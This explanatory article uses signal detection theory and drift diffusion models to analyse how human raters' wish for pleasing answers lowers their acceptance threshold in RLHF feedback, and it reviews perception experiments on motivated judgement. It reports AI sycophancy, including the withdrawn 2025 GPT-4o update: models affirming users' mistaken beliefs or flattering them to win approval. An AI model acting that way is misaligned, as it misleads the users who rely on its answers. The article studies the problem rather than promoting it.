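# How a rater's wish for a pleasing answer moves the acceptance threshold in human feedback

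## What are sensitivity and the decision criterion, and how do they apply to rating AI answers?

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgements. People read a model's answers and record which ones they prefer or accept, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like those. These people are raters, whether they are paid annotators or users clicking a thumbs-up button. Raters sometimes want an answer to be correct because it agrees with them or flatters them, or because accepting it would finish the job. A pleasing answer is one that the rater wants to be correct, whether or not it is.

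A rater's wish for a pleasing answer could make the rater worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Or it could leave that ability unchanged but lower the amount of evidence the rater needs before accepting an answer. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, measures the ability as sensitivity and the amount of evidence needed as the criterion. The distinction matters for training because a rater with poor sensitivity wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects more answers, while a rater with a lowered criterion for pleasing answers makes errors that mostly favour those answers.

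### How human feedback trains a model

The process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several ways of collecting the feedback. Many applications put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a single answer. A rater can also score an answer from 1 to 5. In the most common format for training, the rater compares two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is better, often on a graded scale that developers later reduce to a plain choice. The records of these choices are called preference data.

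A preferred answer isn't necessarily correct, because raters pick the better of the answers they see, and all of them may be wrong. The rater often also wrote the prompt, because the conversation has to continue in real time. Lambert lists an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether developers should separate the two roles.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model from 2022, set the standard recipe, which Lambert lays out in three steps. Developers first train a language model on about 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. They then train a second model, the reward model, on preference data (33,000 prompts in this case) to predict which responses raters will prefer. In the last step the first model writes answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first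 model towards higher scores. The objective of that step is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) the reward model's score, E an average over prompts and answers, and π the model in training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, the model as it stood before this step. D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Correctness enters this formula only through r, and therefore only as far as the raters' judgements tracked it.

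Since 2022, many training recipes have added a stage in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems. Many teams also use AI models in place of some human raters, though the leading companies do not disclose the proportions. Developers still use human choices as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

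Feedback from ordinary users can also enter training directly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Small trials before the launch had looked good because users liked the model. The update also changed other things, including how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

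### What counts as sycophancy

The behaviour in that episode is called sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces the term in AI research to work by Perez and colleagues in 2022 and finds that researchers have used it inconsistently since. Two researchers renamed their subject "agreeableness bias" between drafts of one paper. Most definitions share a core, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes as a tendency to affirm the user's stance "even when it conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment". For example, a model may confirm a mistaken calculation or accept a flawed premise.

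The condition in that definition matters because a model that agrees with a user who is right has done nothing wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the model backs something the user asserts, wants or believes about themselves when it should have corrected, qualified or resisted it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) classes agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 as sycophantic agreement, and agreeing with one who says 6 as genuine agreement. It treats telling the user that they are brilliant as a separate behaviour, sycophantic praise. It also excludes cases where the model does not know the right answer, to avoid mistaking ignorance for deference.

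Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants when it should correct them. The criterion, by contrast, is a property of the people who rate the model's answers, and measuring it requires some theory.

### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces it to two 1954 papers, one by Peterson and colleagues and one by Van Meter and Middleton. Psychologists adopted it for experiments on hearing and vision, and researchers have since applied it to memory, medical images and airport baggage screening.

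The theory starts from the fact that evidence is noisy. Landy's example is a person on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, smells a trace of perfume, sees a faint outline and has to decide whether somebody is coming. The theory assumes that the observer combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next.

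A rater checking an AI answer is in much the same position. The clues might be whether a figure matches something the rater remembers, or whether the steps of an argument hold together. Correct answers produce stronger evidence on average, but some look doubtful, and some incorrect answers look convincing. The same rater may also weigh the same answer differently when tired. If we plot how often each strength of evidence occurs, we get two overlapping bell curves, with incorrect answers on the left and correct answers on the right. No rule can get every case in the overlap right, so the rater needs a cut-off and accepts only answers whose evidence lies above it.

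Each verdict then has one of four outcomes. Suppose that a rater judges 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers on matters of no personal interest, and that the results are these:

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Hit: 69 | Miss: 31 |
| Answer is incorrect | False alarm: 31 | Correct rejection: 69 |

The hit rate H is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, here 69%. The false alarm rate F is the share of incorrect answers that the rater accepts, here 31%. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F, so only two of the table's four rates are independent.

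From these two rates we can work out where the cut-off lies on each curve. The tool is the function z, which turns a proportion into a distance from the mean of a bell curve in standard deviations: z(0.50) = 0, z(0.69) = 0.5, z(0.84) = 1 and z(0.31) = −0.5, to the nearest tenth. If 69% of the correct-answer curve lies above the cut-off, the cut-off must sit half a standard deviation below that curve's mean. If 31% of the incorrect-answer curve lies above it, the cut-off must sit half a standard deviation above that curve's mean. The two means are therefore one standard deviation apart. This distance is the sensitivity, d' (pronounced "dee-prime"):

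d' = z(H) − z(F) = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1

The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the two means:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 = −[0.5 + (−0.5)]/2 = 0

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, use the same pair of formulas. A criterion of zero means the rater leans neither way. A negative criterion means the rater accepts answers more readily, and a positive one means the rater needs more evidence to accept them.

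Some authors measure the criterion from a different starting point, which can make its sign misleading. Landy, for example, measures it from the mean of the left-hand curve. In Landy's worked example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60, which gives a d' of 1.17 and a criterion of 0.39. Measured from the midpoint, the same observer's criterion is −0.20, a slight lean towards "yes", so it would be a mistake to read the positive 0.39 as caution.

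Both formulas also fail if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This can easily happen when a rater has seen only a few incorrect answers. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the count in each of the four cells before computing the rates.

### The same rater on pleasing answers

In a second hypothetical test, the same rater judges 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers that they would like to be correct, and accepts 84% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. Sensitivity is z(0.84) − z(0.50) = 1 − 0 = 1, so the rater separates correct from incorrect answers as well as they did on neutral material. The criterion is −(1 + 0)/2 = −0.5, so the cut-off has moved half a standard deviation towards acceptance.

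| | Neutral answers | Pleasing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (H) | 69% | 84% |
| Incorrect answers accepted (F) | 31% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Verdicts that are right | 69% | 67% |
| Accepted answers that are incorrect | 31% | 37% |

Locke and Robinson also give a formula in which the product of c and d' is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence at the cut-off if the answer is correct, divided by its probability if the answer is incorrect. It is 1 for neutral answers and about 0.61 for pleasing ones. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, this rater starts accepting neutral answers when the chance that they are right is 50%, and pleasing answers when it is 38%.

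An accuracy check would probably miss this. False alarms rise by more than half, but accuracy falls only from 69% to 67% because the additional hits nearly offset the additional false alarms. To detect that drop reliably, a company would need more than 7,000 of the rater's judgements on each kind of material (at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success). To detect the rise in false alarms, it would need only about 100 incorrect answers of each kind.

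The problem is worse when most answers are correct, as one would expect from a good model on ordinary questions. If 80% of the answers are correct, the rater's accuracy is still 69% on neutral material but rises to 77% on pleasing material. An accuracy check would then show an improvement, even though the rater accepts half of the wrong answers that are pleasing. Whether a more lenient criterion is a mistake depends on how common correct answers are and how much harm each kind of error does.

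Real observers can differ in their criterion while having similar sensitivity. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment by Aylward, Hales and colleagues in which participants told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone. People with marked symptoms of low mood or anxiety had an average d' of 3.5, against 3.6 for people without symptoms, so the two groups distinguished the tones about equally well. The average criterion was 0.05 for the symptomatic group and −0.13 for the other group, which means the symptomatic group was less ready to report the high tone. A simple score of correct responses would not have separated this difference from hearing ability.

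### The ROC curve

A graph can show sensitivity and the cut-off separately. Its horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, its vertical axis is the hit rate, and each rater in each condition is a single point. If sensitivity stays at d' = 1 while the cut-off moves from very strict to very lenient, the point moves along a bowed line from the bottom left corner to the top right, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The rater's two results, 31% false alarms with 69% hits and 50% false alarms with 84% hits, are both on this curve. A stricter cut-off at c = 0.5 gives another point on it, with 16% false alarms and 50% hits.

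A change in sensitivity moves the rater's point to a different curve. If the pleasing material had halved the rater's sensitivity and left the criterion at zero, false alarms would have risen to 40% and hits would have fallen to 60%. A rise in both rates therefore points to a shift in the criterion, while a rise in false alarms with a fall in hits points to a loss of sensitivity. Raters who cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones fall on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The area under the curve measures sensitivity and is 0.5 for the diagonal and 0.76 for d' = 1. It equals the proportion of pairs in which an unbiased rater, shown one correct and one incorrect answer, would pick the correct one.

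Researchers can trace several points of the curve without running separate strict and lenient sessions. As Landy explains, they can ask for confidence on a five-point scale, from "sure it is not" to "sure it is", and treat each of the four boundaries between neighbouring options as a cut-off, which gives four points on the curve.

### When the two curves differ in width

The formulas for d' and c assume equal variance, meaning that the two bell curves are equally wide. This assumption may not hold for AI answers. Incorrect answers could well vary more than correct ones, since some contain an absurd blunder and others a single wrong digit.

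If the two curves differ in width, moving the cut-off alone changes d'. For example, the curve for correct answers might be 1.5 times as wide as the other, with the rater's neutral results again 69% and 31%. If the rater then lowers the cut-off enough to accept 50% of the incorrect answers, the hit rate rises to 80%, rather than the 84% expected with equal widths, and the formula gives d' = 0.83. A researcher would report that pleasing answers had damaged the rater's discrimination, although neither curve had changed. If the curve for correct answers is narrower by the same factor, d' appears to rise to 1.25. Small changes in d' between neutral and pleasing material are therefore weak evidence of a change in discrimination when a study has only one pair of rates for each.

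A researcher can solve this by collecting several points and plotting them with both rates converted by z. Landy shows that the points fall on a straight line with a slope of one when the variances are equal. When the variances are unequal, the line is still straight, but its slope is the width of the incorrect-answer curve divided by the width of the correct-answer curve, which is 0.67 in the first example above. A researcher who knows the slope can tell a moved cut-off from a change in sensitivity.

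### Applying the theory to AI answers

*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) applied sensitivity and the criterion to a version of the Turing test in which interrogators tried to tell a person's responses from a model's. It found that GPT-4 had lower sensitivity as an interrogator than humans did. The criterion in that study measured a lean towards one of the two positions in which a response could appear, not readiness to accept an answer as correct.

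To measure that second kind of criterion, a study needs raters who judge correctness and an answer key that is independent of them. Everyday feedback often lacks both, because a thumbs-up may reward tone or speed and many claims have no answer key. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort users' claims into seven classes, including contested claims, claims that rest on faith or values, and personal experiences that no outsider can verify. These three kinds have no agreed correct answers from which to compute a hit rate, so factual questions give the cleanest measurements.

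Even with a perfect key, the two rates determine only where the cut-off sits relative to the two curves. Suppose that wishing made every pleasing answer, correct or incorrect, seem half a standard deviation better supported, and that the rater kept the old cut-off. The rater would again accept 84% of the correct answers and 50% of the incorrect ones, and c would again be −0.5.

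## How can wanting an answer to be true change a verdict?

A rater's criterion of −0.5 on pleasing answers may reflect a response bias, which changes what people report but not what they perceive or understand. It may also reflect an evidence bias (vision researchers call it a perceptual bias), which makes pleasing answers seem better supported than they are.

A wish could reach a verdict by four routes. Accepting may bring the rater some benefit, or the rater may expect a pleasing answer to be correct before reading it. The evidence may register as stronger than it is. The rater may also check a pleasing answer less, or in a way that favours it. Each leaves a somewhat different trace:

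| Route | What changes | d' | c | Where else it should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for accepting | Cut-off | Same | Lower | Shift disappears when the payoff does |
| Raised expectation | Cut-off | Same | Lower | Odds the rater would give before reading the answer |
| Evidence bias | Position of both curves | Same | Lower | Tasks that ask for no verdict |
| Selective or shortened checking | Evidence the rater collects | Usually changes | Often lower | Time spent, and what the rater looks at |

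### Wishing and being paid

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a mole is harmless, and the chatbot says it is. The user wants the mole to be harmless, but no verdict on the answer will change the mole. This is outcome desire, a stake in what is actually the case. An annotator who can go home after accepting an answer has a response payoff, a gain from giving one response rather than the other. The annotator need not care whether the answer is correct, so only the user wants something to be true.

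Everyday ratings often mix wanting an answer to be true with wanting to give a particular verdict. Someone who asks a chatbot to settle an argument hopes to be right, and may also enjoy clicking thumbs-up on an answer that agrees with them. Experimenters can separate the two motives. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) paid participants a bonus for being in the better of two situations, whatever they judged. In *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) tied a larger reward to one of two responses.

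### The best cut-off

An ideal rater would respond to a payoff and ignore a wish. To see why, we need the rule for the best cut-off, which Landy derives from expected values. Each of the four outcomes has a value V to the rater. For a given strength of evidence, accepting brings on average

P(correct | evidence) × V(hit) + P(incorrect | evidence) × V(false alarm)

and rejecting brings

P(correct | evidence) × V(miss) + P(incorrect | evidence) × V(correct rejection).

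Accepting is the better choice when the odds that the answer is correct are at least [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The rater should therefore accept once the likelihood ratio reaches a value β (unrelated to the β in the training objective), where

ln β = ln[ P(incorrect)/P(correct) × (V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)) / (V(hit) − V(miss)) ].

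When the curves are equally wide, c × d' is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the cut-off, so the best cut-off is c = ln β / d'.

Suppose that half the answers are correct, and that a right verdict is worth one point and a wrong verdict nothing. Then β is 1 and the best criterion is zero. Now suppose the rater also gains 0.245 points, about a quarter of the value of a right verdict, for accepting an answer, whether or not it is correct. This raises the values of a hit and a false alarm, so β = (1 − 0.245)/(1.245 − 0) = 0.61 and ln β = −0.5. A rater with d' = 1 should therefore move to c = −0.5, the same shift as in the earlier example.

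An outcome desire, by contrast, leaves β unchanged however strong it is. If the rater gains 0.245 points whenever the answer is correct, whatever the verdict, a hit and a miss both rise in value by that amount. The difference between them is still 1.245 − 0.245 = 1, so β remains 1. If an outcome desire does move verdicts, it must work through something else, such as pleasure in accepting good news (which is itself a response payoff) or a change in expectations, evidence or checking.

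Base rates can justify a much larger shift than this payoff does. If 80% of a model's answers are correct and there is no payoff for accepting, ln β = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. A rater with d' = 1 should then accept 97% of correct answers and 81% of incorrect ones, which makes 81% of the verdicts right. A rater can therefore be very lenient and still honest when the model is usually correct. The two effects add on the logarithmic scale, so if the payoff is included, the same rater's criterion should be −1.89.

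People follow the formula only roughly. Landy reports that they typically move the criterion in the right direction but not far enough, and that in one 2020 experiment the effects of base rates and payoffs were not simply additive.

### Why a weak judge should shift further

Because c is ln β divided by d', the same payoff moves a poor judge further than a good one. For ln β = −0.5, the formula gives:

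| Sensitivity (d') | Best criterion (c) | Correct answers accepted, without and with payoff | Incorrect answers accepted, without and with payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | 84% → 89% | 16% → 23% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 69% → 84% | 31% → 50% |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 60% → 89% | 40% → 77% |

All three raters accept an answer if they think it has at least a 38% chance of being correct. The weakest judge rarely finds evidence clear enough to lower that estimate below 38%, and so accepts most answers.

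Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, use the analogy of walking barefoot through a cluttered room. People step more cautiously when the light is poor, even though there are no more objects and stepping on them hurts no more. In an experiment, participants judged facial expressions for points, and those with lower sensitivity had more extreme criteria. The correlation was weak when payoffs favoured saying "yes" (0.26, among 67 people) and stronger when a low base rate favoured saying "no" (−0.48, among 75). Participants whose criteria were closer to the best one for their sensitivity earned more points. Other researchers have sometimes attributed such correlations to measurement artefacts, but the link with earnings suggests that at least part of the pattern was adaptive.

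Multiplying c by d' gives ln β, which is therefore a fairer way to compare raters than c alone. Suppose that c is −0.25 on easy arithmetic, where d' is 2, and −1.0 on specialist law, where d' is 0.5. In both cases ln β is −0.5, so a single payoff could produce both values of c, and the difference between them doesn't show that people care more about the law.

Lynn and Barrett also show that the most accurate criterion is not always the most rewarding. In one simulated setting, with a d' of 2, the penalty was 15 points for a false alarm and one point for a miss. Accuracy peaked at 84% with a neutral criterion, which earned an average of 7.1 points per decision. A stricter criterion of 0.4 lowered accuracy to 82% but earned 7.5. A rater who gains from accepting an answer may likewise be acting sensibly from their own point of view while giving the developer worse labels.

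### Desire and expectation

People tend to expect what they want. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) explain why such figures do not show that the wish caused the expectation in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a review of experiments on wishful thinking. What voters know about a candidate may shape both their preference and their prediction, and some voters may come to favour the candidate they expect to win.

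Desire and expectation are also hard to separate in ratings of AI answers. A user who holds a belief usually thinks there are good reasons for it, and so expects an answer that agrees to be correct. If 80% of the user's beliefs on the subject are true, that expectation is sound, and the formula gives a more lenient threshold even if the user has no wish for agreement. The same applies to partisans judging political claims. In a medical example from Gesiarz and colleagues, patients seek a second opinion less often after good news than after bad, but a dire diagnosis may also be rarer and therefore less believable. To isolate the effect of desire, a researcher has to control which answers are desirable independently of how likely each is to be correct.

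In marked-card experiments, participants know what share of a deck is marked and predict whether the next card will be. A marked card is desirable in some decks and undesirable in others. Krizan and Windschitl found that in such games of chance, desire had a substantial average effect on people's predictions but a negligible one on the probabilities they stated. One explanation, from Price and Marquez, is that people require a lower probability to predict an outcome they want, which would be a shift in the criterion with no change in belief.

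Desire may sometimes change what people believe as well as what they say. The card experiments do not rule this out, because participants who are asked for a probability can copy it from the composition of the deck, whatever they wish for. The effect on predictions was also largest at 50%, where neither prediction is better than the other and desire may only have broken a tie. In seven studies with more realistic outcomes, such as dart throws and stock prices, researchers asked for likelihoods. Four found a significant effect of desire, and the average effect was small.

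A wish does not always make people more optimistic. Five of the nine mechanisms that Krizan and Windschitl describe could lower a person's expectations, for instance when the person braces for disappointment. The prospect of being proved wrong can also restrain optimism, but less so for a rater who expects nobody to check the verdict.

### Evidence that seems stronger than it is

A bias in the evidence that moves both curves up by the same amount changes c exactly as lowering the cut-off would, so collecting more verdicts will not show which of the two happened.

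Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. They simulated ten observers, who each judged 1,000 lines as long or short. The lines were 5 or 7 cm long, and perceived length varied around its average with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. Outward tails raised the average by 13%, or about 0.8 cm for a 6 cm line, and inward tails lowered it by the same percentage. The observers answered "long" whenever the perceived length exceeded 6 cm, so they had no response bias. The tails changed c but not d'. When Witt and colleagues simulated a response bias instead, they obtained similar values of c and d'.

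We can check the equivalence by hand. If outward tails add 0.8 cm, the two lines look 7.8 and 5.8 cm long on average. The 6 cm cut-off is then 1.5 standard deviations below 7.8 cm and 0.17 above 5.8 cm, so d' is 1.67 and c is −0.67. Without tails, a cut-off of 5.2 cm is also 1.5 standard deviations below 7 cm and 0.17 above 5 cm, so d' and c are the same.

Researchers have often missed that a change in perception can shift c without changing d'. In one experiment, participants watched two objects meet on a screen and judged whether they had bounced off or passed through each other. A sound at the moment of contact changed c but not d', and the experimenters concluded that the sound had affected decisions and not perception. Witt and colleagues reply that a change in perception would have produced the same result.

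The exception is a manipulation that shifts only one curve, which changes d'. This may happen when the alternative to a signal is an empty display. The exception probably does not apply to AI answers, because an incorrect answer also has content that a wish can make more convincing.

Varying the difficulty can partly test whether the wish acts like a payoff or like added evidence. A fixed payoff should move c further on harder material, where the two curves are closer together, whereas a constant addition to the evidence should move c by the same amount at every difficulty. But a wish may influence vague evidence more than clear evidence, which would make the two explanations harder to tell apart.

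A better check is to ask for something other than a verdict. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) showed participants a line and then asked them either to classify it as longer or shorter than a reference line or to reproduce its length. Participants did not know which task they would get until the line had disappeared. One group saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, another was penalised more for one type of error, and a third saw more lines of one type. All three manipulations moved the criterion, by 0.67, 1.08 and 0.79 standard deviations respectively. Only the illusion changed the reproduced length, by 1.29 standard deviations. The shifts were −0.12 for the penalties and 0.15 for the base rates, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect for either.

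The result is good evidence that payoffs and base rates can change reports without changing perception. It leaves open whether the same is true of outcome desire, because nobody in the experiment had a reason to want a line to be long. Confidence ratings may not be an adequate substitute for reproduction. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* used the same three manipulations and found that the two measures can diverge. For written answers, a comparable task might ask the rater to find the faulty step in an argument.

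### Checking less, or checking again

Wanting an answer to be true can also change how much evidence the rater collects. Suppose a rater normally makes four independent checks, each with a sensitivity (d') of 0.5. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of checks, so together they give d' = 1. If the rater stops after one check of a pleasing answer, d' falls to 0.5 and, with a neutral cut-off, the hit rate falls too. Lowering the cut-off would not reduce the hit rate.

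Selective checking is harder to recognise. Suppose a rater's single check has d' = 1 and a neutral cut-off, and the rater checks a pleasing answer a second time only if it fails the first. The rater rejects the answer only if it fails both checks, which happens to about 10% of correct answers and 48% of incorrect ones. The overall figures are d' = 1.25 and c = −0.68, although the rater used the same neutral cut-off at every check. Sensitivity rises because the rater sometimes collects extra evidence, but it stays below the 1.41 the rater would reach by checking every answer twice and weighing the two checks together.

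Recording what raters look at would help identify this route. Wolf and colleagues found changes in sensitivity only when participants could choose where to look.

### What response times add

Unlike signal detection theory, the drift diffusion model accounts for how long a verdict takes. It treats a decision as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The running total begins at a starting point between two boundaries, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and the first one it reaches determines the verdict. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves. The distance between the boundaries is how much evidence the person requires for either verdict, so less checking of every kind would appear as a shorter distance.

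Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, write the model in a form equivalent to

dy = (±v + b) dt + noise

where y is the running total and t is time. The term v is positive for a correct answer and negative for an incorrect one, and b is a constant push towards acceptance, called drift bias. A lean towards accepting can come either from a positive b or from a starting point closer to the acceptance boundary.

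A shifted starting point and a drift bias can produce the same acceptance rates. With boundaries at 0 and 2, v at 0.4 and a noise variance of 1 per unit of time, a rater who starts at 1 accepts 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones. Moving the starting point to 1.36, or keeping it at 1 and adding a drift bias of 0.4, raises these rates to 83% and 50%. But the response times differ. A shifted starting point matters most in quick decisions, and its effect fades as evidence accumulates, while a drift bias also affects slow decisions.

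Many researchers therefore interpret a shifted starting point as a response bias and a changed drift rate as a change in perception. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found some support for this interpretation in further experiments with the same three manipulations. The effects of penalties and base rates were strongest in the fastest responses, whereas the illusion had about the same effect at every speed.

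But drift can also change for strategic reasons. Kloosterman and colleagues asked 16 people to detect a square in a stream of textures. In lenient blocks they told participants to find as many squares as possible and penalised misses, while in strict blocks they told them to respond only when certain and penalised false alarms. The blocks differed only in these instructions and penalties. The average criterion was 0.73 in the strict blocks and −0.13 in the lenient ones. For 15 of the 16 participants, a model with a changed drift bias fitted the data better than one with a changed starting point. The comparison is not decisive, since both models looked reasonable by eye and participants pressed a button only for "yes", which left no response times for "no".

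Wolf and colleagues also object that a response bias that grows during the decision can look like a change in drift, and that drift rates change in studies of rewarded movements, where participants make no perceptual judgement. In the line experiments, too, penalties and base rates affected drift as well as the starting point, and in one of the three experiments penalties affected drift more than the illusion did. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues conclude that the model can show how manipulations differ within the same task, but cannot identify a perceptual bias from a single condition. Response times for rating AI answers would be even harder to interpret because they include reading time.

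## Does desire move the criterion in perception experiments?

Experiments on vision can test the effect of a wish directly, because the experimenter knows what was on the screen and can make each participant want a particular answer. The modern argument began with an experiment that Balcetis and Dunning published in 2006. As Wolf and colleagues describe it, participants learned that one type of animal, farm animal or sea creature, predicted a pleasant food afterwards and the other an unpleasant one. The crucial picture could be seen as either a seal or a donkey, and most participants reported the animal that went with the pleasant food.

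Balcetis and Dunning took this as evidence that motives influence what people see. Critics objected that participants may have guessed what the experimenters expected, or may have given the answer that suited them. A participant who saw a donkey might well have hoped that answering "seal" would bring the better food. The drawing also has no correct interpretation, so the responses give no hit rate or false alarm rate from which to compute d' or c. Psychologists had a similar argument in the mid-twentieth century over the New Look movement, which held that needs and values influence perception. Critics attributed its findings to faulty methods.

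A better experiment needs pictures with a correct answer, and a reward that the participant's report cannot change.

### A bet on the picture

Leong, Hughes and colleagues (2019) met both conditions in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*. They blended photographs of faces and scenes in varying proportions and asked 30 people in a brain scanner whether each picture contained more face or more scene. A correct answer earned 10 cents. Before each picture appeared, a supposed teammate bet on one of the two categories. The participant won 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong, regardless of the participant's own answer.

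Participants knew that the teammate had not seen the picture and would not learn their answer. The bets were right exactly half the time, so they contained no information, and participants should have ignored them to earn the most. But the odds of answering "scene" were about 1.4 times as high when the teammate had bet on a scene as when the teammate had bet on a face.

The wording of the bet could have caused this without any wish. Someone who has just read the word "scene" may find scenes easier to recognise, an effect called priming. Leong and colleagues therefore ran half of the trials with an opponent instead of a teammate, and in these trials the participant gained when the bet was wrong. A participant who read that the opponent had bet on a scene would want to see a face. Priming would produce more "scene" answers after such a bet, and a wish would produce fewer. Participants gave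 fewer, and their odds of answering "scene" were about 1.6 times as high when the opponent had bet on a face.

In signal detection terms, these effects put the criteria for opposite wishes roughly 0.2 standard deviations apart with a teammate and 0.3 apart with an opponent. The bias cost participants money, and those who leaned further towards the welcome answer earned less (r = −0.49 in the scanner and −0.45 in a second group of 28 people who did the task outside it). Hedging can't explain the bias, because a participant who wanted to offset a lost bet would have leaned towards the unwelcome answer, which earned 10 cents exactly when the bet failed.

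An outcome desire gives an ideal observer no reason to move the cut-off, so something else must have changed. Leong and colleagues fitted drift diffusion models to the answers and response times, scoring each model so that a lower number means a better fit:

| What the wish was allowed to change | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,735 |
| Starting point only | 12,619 |
| Drift rate only | 12,546 |
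| Starting point and drift rate | 12,535 |

The model with both changes fitted best, mostly because of the drift bias. Adding a drift bias to the model with a shifted starting point improved the score by 84 points, while adding a shifted starting point to the model with a drift bias improved it by only 11. In the combined model, the 95% interval for the starting-point effect just included zero (−0.003 to 0.105), while the interval for the drift effect excluded it (0.015 to 0.168). Consistent with this, the bias was largest in the fastest fifth of responses and shrank as responses became slower, but it was still visible in the slowest fifth, where a shifted starting point alone would no longer have had an effect.

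Since a drift bias can also have strategic causes, Leong and colleagues tested whether the wish affected activity in the visual parts of the brain. Using a separate task with unblended pictures, they trained a classifier to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face or a scene, then applied it to activity recorded while participants viewed the blended pictures. The classifier gave a higher probability of a scene when the participant wanted to see one (p = 0.04). People with a larger bias in brain activity also had a larger bias in their answers (a correlation of 0.69), and the bias in brain activity was associated with the drift bias but not with the starting point.

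The starting point was associated with a different region, the nucleus accumbens, which is active when people anticipate a reward. Before the picture appeared, activity there was already higher on trials that ended in the welcome answer. Leong and colleagues conclude that the wish caused both a response bias and an evidence bias. A 2021 follow-up by Leong, Dziembaj and D'Esposito, cited by Wolf and colleagues, linked the evidence bias to arousal as measured by the pupils.

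This is the strongest evidence in the perception literature that wanting an outcome can change the evidence itself, but it has weaknesses. The average effect on the classifier was only just significant, and it came only from the half of participants whose answers were most biased. Each picture also stayed on the screen for four seconds, long enough for participants to look mainly at the parts that favoured the answer they wanted.

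Leong and colleagues also found that the most biased participants were not simply worse at the task. The proportion of scene in the picture affected the drift rate about equally in people with high and low bias. Because this comparison is between people, it does not show whether having a bet on the picture changed any one person's sensitivity.

### Stopping early on a welcome conclusion

In real life, people often decide how much evidence to look at. Gesiarz and colleagues built this choice into a game in which 84 people recruited online watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each item had a 60% chance of being a television in a television factory and a 40% chance in a telephone factory. Participants could watch as many items as they liked before answering.

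Each participant had "invested" in one type of factory. They gained points for visiting that type and lost points for visiting the other, whatever they answered. Correct answers earned points separately. The experimenters varied the amounts from round to round and did not disclose them, so participants could not work out a strategy from the stakes. They also used comprehension questions to check that participants understood the investment bonus did not depend on their judgement.

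Participants judged the factory to be the welcome one more often than it was. They reached that conclusion after watching fewer items, and with a smaller majority of items supporting it. They mistook 31% of unwelcome factories for welcome ones but only 25% of welcome factories for unwelcome ones. If we treat the welcome factory as the signal, these error rates give a d' of 1.18 and a criterion of −0.09. A second experiment with 92 people replicated the results.

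Either a shifted starting point or a drift bias could produce early stopping without a separate rule for good news. The best-fitting drift diffusion model included both. The shift in starting point was very small, with an average of 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 1 is the welcome boundary, and 62% of participants had a shift in that direction. The drift bias was more common, appearing in 87% of participants. Gesiarz and colleagues point out that further evidence can overcome a biased starting point, but watching longer may not help if people also give too much weight to welcome evidence.

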